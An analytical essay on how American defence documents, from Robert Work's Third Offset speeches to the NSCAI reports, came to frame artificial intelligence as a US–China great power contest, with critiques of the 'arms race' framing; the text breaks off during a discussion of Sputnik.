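# AI as great power competition: the US–China race in American national security documents

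## How US defence documents returned to great power competition

Great power competition is the view that rivalry among the strongest states, chiefly the United States, China and Russia, is the main fact of world politics. In the late 2010s it became the organising idea of American defence planning. Officials and their advisers soon described artificial intelligence in the same terms, as a field in which the United States and China compete for the lead. In November 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress had created the year before, opened the main part of its *Interim Report* (2019) with the "convergence of the artificial intelligence revolution and the reemergence of great power competition". The commission warned that the two together threatened American military superiority and the country's lead in innovation.

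The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took its wording on great power competition almost unchanged from its vice chairman, Robert Work. In December 2015, when he was deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, Work spoke of "the reemergence of great power competition." The phrase implies that such competition had gone away. Work defined the competition as a military problem and proposed AI as part of the remedy.

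### The commission

Congress created the commission in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, one of the yearly laws that set defence policy, and asked it how the United States could advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" to meet its security and defence needs. NSCAI's *Final Report* summarises the topics Congress wanted covered: national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, international cooperation, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future course of AI. Competitiveness and advantage suggest a rival state, but the summary names none, and the commissioners introduced the great-power framing themselves.

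Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members, who were technologists, business executives, university leaders and national security professionals. Several came from large technology companies, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. It started in March 2019 and issued an initial report that July, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and its final report in March 2021. The commissioners sent Congress recommendations throughout because they thought AI was moving too fast to wait for the final report.

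### The Pentagon in 2015

For about 25 years after the Cold War, the United States had no rival of comparable power, and after September 2001 its defence planners concentrated on terrorist groups and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Greg Grant, who had written speeches for three secretaries of defense, told Manea (2018) that the department was "strategically adrift" when Robert Work became deputy secretary in 2014, and that it gave little thought to great power adversaries. Grant was an insider recalling events a few years later, but Work's speeches from the time broadly support his account. They also show how quickly the language hardened.

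Work and Palomeros addressed a forum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in January 2015 (*The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, 2015). Work listed three surprises of the previous year: Russia's annexation of Crimea, the Islamic State's advance into Iraq, and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. His department had asked whether these upset the assumptions of its 2014 strategy and answered "no, at least not yet". He called Russia and China "large advanced states" and placed them somewhere in the middle of a range of competitors that ran from North Korea and Iran to armed groups.

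By June, Work was describing the "possible reemergence of great-power competitions" as the most significant challenge to American leadership, according to the Pentagon's news service (Pellerin, 2015). In November, at a security conference in Halifax, Canada, he dropped the word "possible" and said, "Great power competition has returned." He added that during the easy years "our strategic muscles atrophied" (C4ISRNET, 2015).

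Work (2015) made the full argument on 14 December, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. He described an interval between great power rivalries in which the United States was the world's only great power. It began in May 1989, when the first President Bush said that containing the Soviet Union would no longer guide defence planning. It ended between December 2013, when China started to reclaim land in the South China Sea, and March 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea.

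Work took his definition of a great power from the political scientist John Mearsheimer. Under this definition, a great power must be able to put up a serious fight against the dominant state, here the United States, in an all-out conventional war, and must have a nuclear deterrent that can survive a first strike. Work deliberately chose this narrow test, which considers a rival's capabilities and leaves aside its intentions, wealth and appeal to others. Even so, he stopped short of saying that Russia and China met it, saying instead that if they were not yet great powers, they were well on their way.

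### Offsets, and why the third one needed AI

An offset strategy is a way to deter an opponent that has more soldiers and tanks without matching its numbers. Planners pick a technology in which their side leads, design new units and tactics around it, and demonstrate the result so that the opponent doubts an attack would succeed. Robert Work identified two earlier American examples.

In the early 1950s President Eisenhower faced 175 Soviet divisions and estimated that the West would need 92 to have any chance of stopping them. Politics and budgets did not allow for that many, so he relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for the battlefield. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, and the threat to answer a tank attack with them was no longer believable. In 1973 a Pentagon research programme recommended conventional weapons that almost never miss. In 1982 the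 military tested Assault Breaker, a system that combined airborne sensors with missiles that scatter anti-tank munitions. Within two years, by Work's account, the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons would serve the same purpose as tactical nuclear weapons.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset in November 2014 in response to the spread of precision weapons. Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity with the United States in these weapons. In a war with either, American forces would have to break into a distant theatre under missile fire and fight an equally well-armed enemy there, all while under cyber and electronic attack.

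Work turned to AI mostly for speed. Israel's Iron Dome air defence already calculated automatically which incoming rockets would land on empty ground, because a human operator could not keep up. American aircraft that met an unfamiliar enemy signal had to bring it home for study, whereas a learning machine might work out a response during the flight. Work also described a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One climbs above the others, detects an unfamiliar defence and reports back. A learning system proposes a change, a human commander approves it, and the next seven missiles fly with altered software.

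He grouped these ideas into five components: learning machines, people and machines making decisions together, devices that assist soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and semi-autonomous weapons on a shared network. He said that only people should decide when to use lethal force, but he allowed an exception for machines that defend against attacks too fast for people to respond to.

The evidence that AI was ready for this was thin, as Work partly admitted. He cited members of the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, who believed that AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point, although "we are unable to scientifically prove it". He also cited a bank's forecast about robots in factories, and reports that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy and that Russia's chief of the general staff had talked of fully robotic units. The advisers had concluded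 that the United States was already in this competition and should "be prepared to dominate it".

That advice is hard to reconcile with a difference between AI and the technologies of the earlier offsets. Military laboratories had developed the key technologies of the 1950s and 1970s, and in 1975 the planners knew that the Soviet Union could not copy American electronics. Companies were driving AI, so everyone would have it. Work compared the position to the years between the world wars, when all the major armies could get radios, aircraft and tanks, but Germany gained by combining them into blitzkrieg. He warned against counting on a lasting advantage. Others would follow fast, which was acceptable "as long as we're a fast leader". The United States would therefore have to keep its lead in a contest with no obvious end.

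He denied that any of this was preparation for war. The aim, Pellerin reported in *Work* (2016), was "comprehensive stability", which meant removing any incentive to strike first and, if fighting did start, ending it before it turned nuclear. But the range of opponents had narrowed. By December 2016, deterring Russia and China was the "entire focus" of the Third Offset, according to Pellerin's *Offset Strategy Depends on Deterring Great Powers, Work Says* (2016).

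### From speeches to doctrine

Donald Trump's first administration put the phrase "great power competition" into the country's highest strategy documents. The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2017) said that such competition had "returned" after years in which people had dismissed it as a thing of the past. It called China and Russia "revisionist powers" and accused earlier governments of complacency since the 1990s. It also argued that Americans wrongly saw the world as either at peace or at war, when it was "an arena of continuous competition".

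Defense One's *New National Security Strategy Sees Rising Russia, Retreat on 'Democratic Peace'* (2017) judged that the new strategy shared much with Barack Obama's last one but gave first place to great power competition, a concept Obama had preferred not to state openly. This is true of Obama's White House, but his Pentagon had been stating it openly for two years. The 2017 strategy changed the idea's priority more than its content.

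The Pentagon followed in January 2018. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) states that "Inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern". Strategic competition, the official near-synonym for great power competition, means long-term rivalry short of war across military, economic and technological fields. The Pentagon's planners counted diplomacy, finance, intelligence and law enforcement among its instruments. The term is broader than Mearsheimer's test, since a state can compete strategically over trade rules or telephone networks without considering all-out war.

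The 2018 strategy contains some language similar to Work's. He had said in Halifax that strategic muscles "atrophied", and the strategy begins with the country emerging from "a period of strategic atrophy". The similar wording proves little by itself, but Work also had a connection to Elbridge Colby, who led the team that drafted the strategy. Colby described how it was made in a January 2019 hearing, printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *China and Russia* (2020). His team had reported to Secretary James Mattis and to two successive deputy secretaries, the first of whom was Work. Work had also quoted Colby in his December 2015 speech, on technology as the "elixir" of military strength.

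### AI becomes the thing competed for

Both strategies treated AI as one of several means of keeping an edge over rivals, and neither gave it the place that Work had given it. The White House listed eight emerging technologies to prioritise, including data science, encryption, gene editing and nanotechnology, with AI last. The next sentence singled out AI as a field that was "progressing rapidly". But the list appears in the chapter on prosperity, seven pages before the strategy discusses the return of great power competition in its chapter on military strength. The Pentagon's list also had eight entries, with AI third, between "big data" analytics and autonomy. The Pentagon also promised to invest broadly in military uses of AI, as one of eight areas of modernisation alongside nuclear forces, missile defence and logistics.

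The speeches of 2015 had treated AI as a way for the great powers to gain military advantage, but by late 2017 AI was also described as the object of their competition. In November, a month before the White House strategy, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017) described an international competition "over artificial intelligence". It reported a warning from Work, who had by then left office, that the United States faced a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that many Americans took as proof that they were falling behind. In July 2017, China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

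The headline of Cohen's story also shows how loosely people had begun to use "arms race". Strictly, an arms race is rival states building up weapons in response to each other. This is narrower than technological competition, which can also involve products such as translation programs and tools for reading X-rays. These are not weapons, and companies rarely release them in response to a foreign army.

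"We are in a strategic competition," the commissioners wrote in 2019, and "AI will be at the center." In their covering letter, Schmidt and Work said that developments in AI could not be separated from the emerging competition with China, which the commission called "our most serious strategic competitor". The commission thus gave a central place to a technology that earlier documents had put in the middle or at the end of a list, and it singled out China from the two rivals that Work had paired in 2015.

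NSCAI also broadened what the rivalry covered. It called AI "really a general purpose technology", meaning one used across the whole economy, as electricity is, and said that its own description of AI as dual-use, or usable for both civilian and military purposes, was too simple. The commissioners expected the country with the strongest economic base to lead the world, and they expected that base to depend increasingly on AI. Work's narrower test had deliberately left out economic strength. In Pentagon speeches, "great power competition" had been a claim about who could win a conventional war, and the commission now used it for a claim about research funding, immigration and company profits as well.

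### The wording after the commission

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, has updated one report on the subject under a single number, and its titles show the phrase "great power competition" becoming established. The December 2017 edition was titled *A Shift in the International Security Environment* (2017). By September 2019 the service had retitled it *Renewed Great Power Competition* (2019), and the August 2024 edition is titled *Great Power Competition* (2024).

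Joe Biden's administration kept the idea but mostly used the softer term "strategic competition". In the passages that the Congressional Research Service quotes, its October 2022 National Security Strategy describes "a competition" under way "between the major powers" and an "era of strategic competition". It also names a second challenge, problems such as climate change and pandemics that cross borders whatever the great powers do. It distinguishes Russia, an immediate threat, from China, the only competitor with both the intent and, increasingly, the means to reshape the international order. The National Defense Strategy of the same month calls China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures its own forces, and describes conflict with it as "neither inevitable nor desirable".

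### Was it a good description?

Analysts at the Congressional Research Service consider Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea, the first forcible seizure of one European country's territory by another since the Second World War, the sharpest single marker of the return to great power competition. They trace the first signs to 2006–2008, when Vladimir Putin publicly rejected a world with one dominant power, Russia invaded Georgia, and a financial crisis persuaded many in China that the United States was in decline. China's part in this change was gradual. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said in January 2015 that China's defence budget had grown by double-digit percentages in nearly every year of the past decade, while the Pentagon had cut $790 billion from its spending plans.

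Colby gave senators the most careful version of the military case. He argued that the danger is a fait accompli, in which China seizes Taiwan, or Russia the Baltic states, before American forces arrive, and then relies on nuclear weapons to make a counterattack too risky. Since the 1991 Gulf War, the United States has tended to build up forces for months before striking, which would give an attacker time to carry out such a plan. The United States therefore needs forces that can blunt an invasion from its first hours, and because these are expensive, it must do less elsewhere, above all in the Middle East. Here the phrase "great power competition" is useful because it gives a department with too many tasks a basis for deciding which ones to drop.

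Critics reply that the phrase "great power competition" describes a situation but not what the United States wants from it. A government can accept that great powers compete and still not know whether it seeks victory, a stable balance or a settlement. The 2018 strategy commits the United States to out-innovating its rivals, but its "most far-reaching objective" is a military relationship with China marked by transparency and non-aggression. Colby would answer that the strategy does have an aim, to stop any hostile power from dominating Asia or Europe. That is fair, but the aim comes from an older doctrine about the balance of power, and one could hold it without using the phrase. Colby also told the senators that a commission reviewing the strategy had found "confusing and incompatible signals" inside the Pentagon about how to carry it out. He blamed the execution, but it is at least as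 likely that officials who agreed on the label had not agreed on what followed from it.

Hass and Balin, two China specialists at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, raised a different objection, specifically about AI, during Trump's first term. They wrote that the great power framing and its "arms race" analogies had done "more to conceal than clarify". It hid the fact that the two countries were together pulling ahead of everyone else. Of roughly 4,500 companies working on AI, about half operated in the United States and a third in China, and the two countries' researchers and investors were closely connected. The framing also hid problems the two governments shared, such as lost jobs and the danger that automated weapons would escalate a clash at sea. If each side sees every advance by the other as its own loss, neither has a reason to coordinate on these problems.

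The officials who used the phrase never ruled out cooperation. Work wanted continued military contacts with China, and the White House offered in 2017 to cooperate "across areas of mutual interest". Hass and Balin, who criticised the phrase, accepted that the rivalry was intensifying and that the United States should guard its key technologies. The two sides disagree about how much of the relationship the word "competition" should cover, and on AI the critics have the stronger case. In defence planning, officers can ask whether an invasion of Taiwan would fail, and change their plans if the answer is no. There is no comparable test for AI, which companies in both countries build and sell, and which rivals can copy within months or years. Work had said in 2015 that no lead of this kind would last, yet in 2021 the commission he helped to run presented its recommendations as "a strategy for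 winning the AI era".

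## The commission's argument for an AI contest with China

The commissioners spread their case for a contest with China across their two interim reports and the 16 chapters of the final report. Some of the most revealing passages are in covering letters and endnotes. Put in order, the argument has five steps.

1. AI adds to every kind of national power. It "will shape the future of power", the commissioners wrote in 2019, by driving advances in commerce, transport, health, education, finance, government and defence. NSCAI supported this mainly by explaining why the technology would not slump again, as it had in two earlier "AI winters" when research money dried up. Processors had become faster, data more plentiful and algorithms better. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the October 2020 report, the co-chairs added a few demonstrations, among them a program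 that wrote prose like a person's and software that beat an experienced pilot in a simulated dogfight.

2. China intends to lead in AI and is closing the gap. The evidence of intent is the plan that China published in 2017. As evidence of progress, the commissioners cited a thirtyfold rise in China's total research spending between 1991 and 2015. They also cited a forecast from the Allen Institute for AI, an American laboratory, that Chinese authors would overtake Americans among the most-cited 10 per cent of papers in 2020 and among the top 1 per cent by 2025. They pointed to a "national team" of companies, including Baidu and Tencent, that served government aims in AI, and to military-civil fusion, China's policy of turning civilian research to military use. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the final report, they wrote that the leading indexes generally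 still put the United States ahead, but they gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it in the coming decade.

3. Whoever applies AI first gains an advantage that lasts. Advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", NSCAI concluded in 2021. The commissioners mentioned several mechanisms in different places. The technical leader gets the best chance to set international standards. The owner of the data from new mobile networks can keep improving its systems. In battle, software that perceives and acts faster than people can will count for more than the size of an army. In NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*, they backed the military version of the claim with testimony from 2017 by General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expected the United States to lose its ability to project power within five years.

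4. The rival is authoritarian, so values are at stake. After listing China's achievements in AI research and business, the commissioners wrote that none of this would worry them on security grounds if the country did not have a "single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". Their main evidence was Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, where Human Rights Watch had documented the authorities collecting voice samples and DNA and using AI to track the population.

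5. The American government must therefore lead, spend and field AI quickly. The commissioners saw no way to protect Americans, or to shape international norms, unless the United States was "leading the way in application". Federal research spending had fallen from 1.86 per cent of national income in 1964 to 0.61 per cent in 2017. In 2018 the National Science Foundation paid for $165 million of core AI research and had no money for another $185 million of proposals that its reviewers rated well. By 2021 the commissioners wanted $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026, and armed forces and intelligence agencies that were "AI-ready" by 2025.

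China's wish to lead is on public record, but its progress is harder to judge. The thirtyfold rise covers research of every kind and starts from a time when China was poor. According to an endnote in the interim report, estimates of China's public spending on AI research ran from a few billion dollars to tens of billions. NSCAI also listed American advantages. About 80 per cent of the foreigners who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there, and the country had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as its nearest competitor.

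The claim about first movers has the least support. The passage the commissioners quoted from Dunford is about American military power in general and does not mention AI. They had also written in 2019 that the algorithms behind AI were publicly available and that development tools were spreading at an accelerating pace, which ought to help latecomers. One way to reconcile these statements is to separate everyday applications from the most advanced systems. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the final report, Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs. A lead in computing power could persist even if anyone can download last year's software. But that argument is about chips and data centres, and the commissioners listed the first-mover advantage among the things "we know" about AI as a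 whole. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), another body that advises Congress, was a little more careful three years later. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), its members expected a lead in key technologies to tip the balance of power, "particularly those with first mover advantages", which implies that some technologies have none.

### How the wording hardened between 2019 and 2021

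In 2019 the commissioners offered seven "consensus principles" to guide their work and the national debate. They held that global leadership in AI is a national security priority, that adopting AI for defence and security is urgent, and that companies and government share responsibility for the safety of Americans. They also held that people matter most, so the country must train its own experts and keep attracting foreign ones. They said government measures to protect American technology must preserve free inquiry. The remaining principles were that ethics and strategic necessity are compatible, and that the American way of using AI must reflect American values, starting with the rule of law.

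None of the seven principles mentions China. The first treats American leadership as something everyone already accepted, although it is also the conclusion of the full argument. The commissioners reasoned that leadership would give the armed forces the best technology and the country a say in international norms. They did not ask at that point whether the United States had to be first to get these benefits or only close to the front.

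The rest of the interim report is often tentative. In a part titled "A Period of Uncertainty and Debate", the commissioners described disputes they had not settled. Many defence experts wanted AI weapons sooner, while some technologists wanted to slow their development or renounce them. Universities and companies valued their work with foreign colleagues, while security officials pointed to theft. The commissioners compared themselves to Americans of the late 19th century trying to foresee what electricity would do to war and society.

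The commissioners called the ties between the two countries' AI communities "entanglement". American universities had trained many of China's best AI researchers, and investors in each country put money into the other's technology companies. About 9 per cent of authors from American institutions at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were probably Chinese nationals. The commissioners also gave grounds for suspicion, citing the Justice Department's count that more than 90 per cent of its cases of economic espionage on behalf of a state between 2011 and 2018 involved China. They decided that the United States did not face a simple choice between cooperating with China and disentangling from it, and that they needed to learn more before recommending specific steps.

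Eleven months later the co-chairs wrote with much more certainty. Their letter in the October 2020 report describes a single competition that combines economic competitiveness, "great power rivalry, and a fierce contest between authoritarianism and democracy". Treating these as one contest makes it harder to end, because governments can compromise on tariffs or missile numbers but not on their political systems. The co-chairs also raised the stakes, writing that whoever won in computing, data and talent would be in a position "to win a much larger game".

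By March 2021 the commission had organised its argument around winning. The second half of its final report is called "Winning the Technology Competition", and Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". Neither the letter nor the executive summary defines winning. The nearest thing to a definition is a set of targets, such as staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Meeting a target like that would not end the competition, because the United States could still lose its lead.

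The commission's language became much more urgent between November 2019 and its final report in 2021, partly because the final report had a different purpose. In November 2019 the commission was eight months old and had said that it was not ready to rank its spending priorities, whereas the final report had to persuade Congress to pay. All 15 commissioners agreed to the final text, according to the preface. But the commission's forecast barely changed. In 2019 the commissioners thought that the United States could lose its place as the main base for AI in the coming decade, and in 2021 they thought that China could take that place in the coming decade.

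### The limits the commissioners set

The commissioners also put limits on the contest, which critics have often overlooked. They rejected a full break with China on trade and research. NSCAI proposed "targeted disentanglement", which meant cutting ties in sectors critical to national security while continuing most joint research and commerce. The reasons, as summarised in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, were mostly about American interests: a broad break could deprive universities and companies of scarce talent, sever efficient supply chains and close off markets and capital. In 2019 the commissioners had also relayed a warning from industry and universities that keeping American know-how and hardware out of China might speed up China's own development. But the principle of "targeted" cuts gives officials no clear stopping point,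 because if AI runs through every part of the economy, as the commissioners believed, they can find a security reason to cut ties almost anywhere.

The commissioners also wanted a regular, high-level science and technology dialogue with China to find joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and to let each government raise concerns about particular uses of technology. In the interim report, they had suggested that American and Chinese researchers meet informally to discuss AI safety, and that the United States work with all nations on applications such as cancer treatment.

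The commission's most concrete proposal for restraint concerned nuclear weapons. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise a nuclear launch, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It conceded that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still help, because the situation was "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

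The commissioners described what game theorists call an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. They wrote that a country has less incentive to build risky automatic systems if it feels confident that its rivals keep humans in charge. In an assurance game, both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each gives it up only for fear that the other will. Even an unverifiable promise may therefore do some good by reducing that fear. It would be worth very little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. In a footnote, the commissioners admitted that a promise would probably not restrain leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

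The commissioners reasoned differently about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human instruction. They had not reached a common view on these weapons in 2019, but in 2021 they opposed a global ban, partly because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Yet they saw some value in a Chinese promise of human control over nuclear launches, which would also be unverifiable. They could defend the difference by arguing that Washington would give up nothing by making the nuclear promise, which was already its policy, while a ban would take away weapons it wanted. They also asked the government to develop ways of verifying future agreements and to open talks with China on how AI might make a crisis escalate. China had resisted a formal dialogue on strategic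 issues for nearly a decade, although Chinese experts had recently joined informal discussions of military AI.

The commission's last caution was that the United States should "acknowledge, but not overstate or seek to replicate" the advantages that an authoritarian government may have in AI. Such a government can collect data with little regard for privacy, order companies to help it, and take more risks in fielding new systems. But the commissioners doubted that a large pool of data was as valuable as many people supposed. China's data on its own shoppers is very good for predicting what they will buy but may not be much use for anything else. The commissioners expected extra data to matter less as algorithms improved and artificial data became available. In 2021 they added that they were not calling for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

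These limits make some of the criticism look overdone. The Nation's hostile article *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* predicted that universities would force out scholars with even the slightest connection to China. The commissioners asked for tighter visa checks to limit "problematic research collaborations", and in 2019 they had taken seriously the concern that imprecise investigations put whole ethnic groups under suspicion. Still, a reader could easily miss the limits. The executive summary of the final report includes the proposals on nuclear weapons and crisis talks but omits targeted disentanglement and the science dialogue. It describes China as "determined to win this contest" and ends with the sentence "America must lead the charge."

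### Winning a general-purpose technology

In 2019 the commissioners called AI a general-purpose technology. In 2021 they wrote that it was "not even comparable" to a general-purpose technology like electricity, but in the next sentence they used Thomas Edison's description of electricity to explain AI. Their hesitation over the comparison is understandable, because no country won a contest over electricity. Some countries adopted it sooner and more widely and grew richer, but that did not stop others from using it.

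Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom NSCAI listed as an adviser in 2019, has built a theory of great power competition on this point. He argues that general-purpose technologies take decades to produce their economic benefits, because factories, offices and schools have to change around them. In his account, most of the gain goes to the country that spreads the technology through the largest part of its economy, even if the inventions came from elsewhere. This differs from the familiar view that a country rises by inventing the main products of a new industry and keeping the profits until others catch up.

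Ding draws on two historical cases. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and related production methods across American manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan held a commanding position in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not because computers spread more widely through the American economy. In his account, a country that wants to adopt a technology widely needs many competent engineers, and the colleges to train them, more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

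If Ding is right, much of the commission's evidence measures the wrong thing. The most-cited papers and the most valuable start-ups indicate who invents, but they are poor guides to whether hospitals, warehouses and army units will use what is invented.

The commissioners agreed with much of this, especially about the armed forces. In NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, they warned that the military could have the right technology and still be at a disadvantage if it failed to adopt the right concepts and operations. In 2019 they complained mainly that the United States was not turning its strengths in AI into security advantages, and they thought reforming organisations would be as important as solving technical problems. NSCAI noted that most service members used powerful computers only to make slides and spreadsheets and send email, and that the Pentagon set its budget by a process that had hardly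 changed since 1961. The commission's plan for a government workforce relied partly on developers with roughly an associate's or bachelor's degree, because agencies could hire or train many more of them than holders of doctorates. Ding recommends something very similar for a whole economy.

The commission recommends better training and faster procurement, which the United States would need even if China had no AI companies. Rivalry may make these reforms more urgent, or easier to get through Congress, but it does not change their content. Other recommendations, such as keeping China two generations behind in chips, make sense only if being ahead is valuable in itself.

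The commissioners have a good reply on military grounds. Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, but a war over Taiwan might last weeks, and the side with better systems in the field on the first day would have an advantage that no later spread of technology could undo. The co-chairs made a more ambitious reply in the October 2020 report, writing that AI was "compressing innovation timescales" and accelerating work in every branch of science and engineering. If AI speeds up invention itself, the leading country could gain a lead that keeps growing, which electricity never provided, and AI would differ from earlier general-purpose technologies. In 2020 the co-chairs could support this claim with only a handful of demonstrations. But the argument that the contest will have a winner depends on it, at least outside the military, because if AI spreads as electricity did, a country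 that adopts it a few years late loses some income but can still catch up.

### The term "arms race"

The commission's list of advisers included other sceptics besides Ding. Heather Roff, Elsa Kania and Paul Scharre had all objected to calling the competition an arms race, or would soon do so. Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) issue on global AI competition that the term was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The journal's editors added that AI is many technologies with a wide variety of uses, most of them probably not military.

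In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took up Roff's point. He wrote that AI is not a weapon, so countries cannot stockpile it like missiles. Spending does not fit an arms race either. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre noted that AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the military best able to absorb a technology available to everyone has the advantage. Ding takes a similar view of economies.

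None of the three denied that the great powers compete over military AI. Kania, in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), thought it clear that the United States, China and Russia were competing in robotics, AI and autonomous systems. The dispute is about whether "arms race", a term that fits some weapons, also fits the whole field. A few writers thought it did. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of the rhetoric people use about AI, cites a 2020 article by Crispin Rovere titled "The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race". The critics have the stronger case on the strict definition of an arms race. Two countries that each built drone swarms to counter the other's would meet that definition, but most competition in AI is not of that kind.

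The commissioners could fairly answer that they rarely used the term "arms race". The 2021 executive summary refers instead to a "race for AI supremacy" and a race to "research, develop, and deploy" AI. They also shared one of the critics' main worries. In 2019 they warned that some countries might lower their safety standards and field AI systems before they were ready, and Scharre made the same point about rushed testing. But they separated weapons from technology less carefully than this answer suggests. The executive summary describes AI capabilities as "the tools of first resort" in a new era of conflict, and in the letter a few pages earlier, Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort". Leaving out the word "arms" also does not answer Ding, whose objection applies to any race with a winner.

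### China's record and the charge of stereotype

Kerry McInerney, who studies race and technology, objects to the part of the argument about values. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race relies on the idea of a "clash of civilizations". The political scientist Samuel Huntington made that phrase famous in 1993, when he predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures. McInerney reasons that if China and the United States are opposed civilisations, cooperation between them looks hopeless from the start, because neither can change what it is. McInerney also sees older fears in the rhetoric, including the "Yellow Peril", the notion that Asians would overrun the West. Another is techno-Orientalism, which portrays Asians as both technologically advanced and less than human, and which shaped American alarm about Japanese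 industry in the 1980s.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a related complaint in *China in Global Tech Discourse*. It says that talk of a "values war" between two countries implies that the rest of the world has no values of its own.

McInerney treats the commission's final report as a prime example of the tensions behind race rhetoric, but most of the evidence comes from American press coverage in 2022 and 2023. The commission's own texts only partly support this reading. The commissioners objected to a regime and cited documented abuses in Xinjiang, an objection that does not depend on any theory of Chinese culture. They praised the "valuable contributions" of Chinese researchers in the United States and wanted more foreign scientists to come and stay. They made immigration a central part of their plan, which is hard to reconcile with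 a belief in a clash of civilisations.

The commissioners were less careful elsewhere. They wrote in 2019 that China aspired to create "social credit systems" that put people on blacklists according to what they buy, where they travel and whom they talk to. The endnote cites four works, three of which have titles that challenge this picture: "China's Orwellian Social Credit Score Isn't Real", "How the West Got China's Social Credit System Wrong" and "The Messy Truth About Social Credit". The commissioners evidently knew that the picture was disputed, and they used it anyway. They also wrote of an "American way of AI", as if respect for law were a national trait. Yet by their own figures at least 74 countries besides China used AI for surveillance, including more than half of the advanced liberal democracies. Courts, elections and a free press separate these democracies from China, and the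 commissioners made a stronger case when they wrote about such institutions than when they wrote about national values.

China's record supports the claim that its government uses AI to repress people, but it gives much less support to the conclusion that the United States must win a race. China was still behind in AI, by the commission's own account, when it built its surveillance system in Xinjiang, and an American lead would not dismantle that system. The commissioners' best answer is that the leading country can shape technical standards and set an example for governments that have not yet decided how to use AI. That is plausible, but leading in research is a slow and indirect way to protect people from surveillance. In 2019 the commissioners also proposed more direct measures: export controls on surveillance technology, sanctions, and rules requiring American companies and universities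 to disclose their ties to the firms that build it. The United States could adopt all of these whether or not it was ahead of China.

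## What the commission's reports take from the Cold War

Most of the commission's recommendations would cost money, create new offices or make old ones work faster. To persuade Congress that the country could do such things, the commissioners pointed to the Cold War. Their reports borrow from it in five main places.

- **Research spending.** In 2019 NSCAI warned that federal research funding had "returned to pre-Sputnik levels" as a share of national income. The commissioners wanted the government to spend several times as much on AI research.
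- **The "triangular alliance".** This is a name for the partnership of government agencies, universities and companies that, in the commission's account, made the country the world's technological leader. The commissioners used it to argue that AI needs federal money even though companies already invest heavily.
- **A second National Defense Education Act.** Congress passed the first in 1958, the year after Sputnik. The commissioners wanted a successor to pay for scholarships, teacher training and school programmes in digital subjects.
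- **A Technology Competitiveness Council.** Schmidt and Work compared it to the National Security Council, which dates from 1947, in order to argue that the White House should direct technology policy.
- **The "window of vulnerability".** In 2021 NSCAI wrote that AI was "expanding the window of vulnerability the United States has already entered", and gave this as a reason to act at once. The phrase comes from an argument about nuclear missiles in the late 1970s.

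The commissioners also denied that the AI contest resembled these episodes, sometimes within a few pages of citing them. The precedents' value depends partly on what happened in the 1950s, and the commissioners simplified that history.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. It weighed about 84 kilograms and did little except send out radio signals. The rocket was more alarming, because one that size could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, warned that the Soviets would soon be dropping bombs from space. Anyone who followed the subject knew a launch was coming. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* recounts that the British weekly New Scientist had described the planned orbit in July, and that the Soviet rocket designer Sergei Korolev had spoken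 in September of imminent launches.

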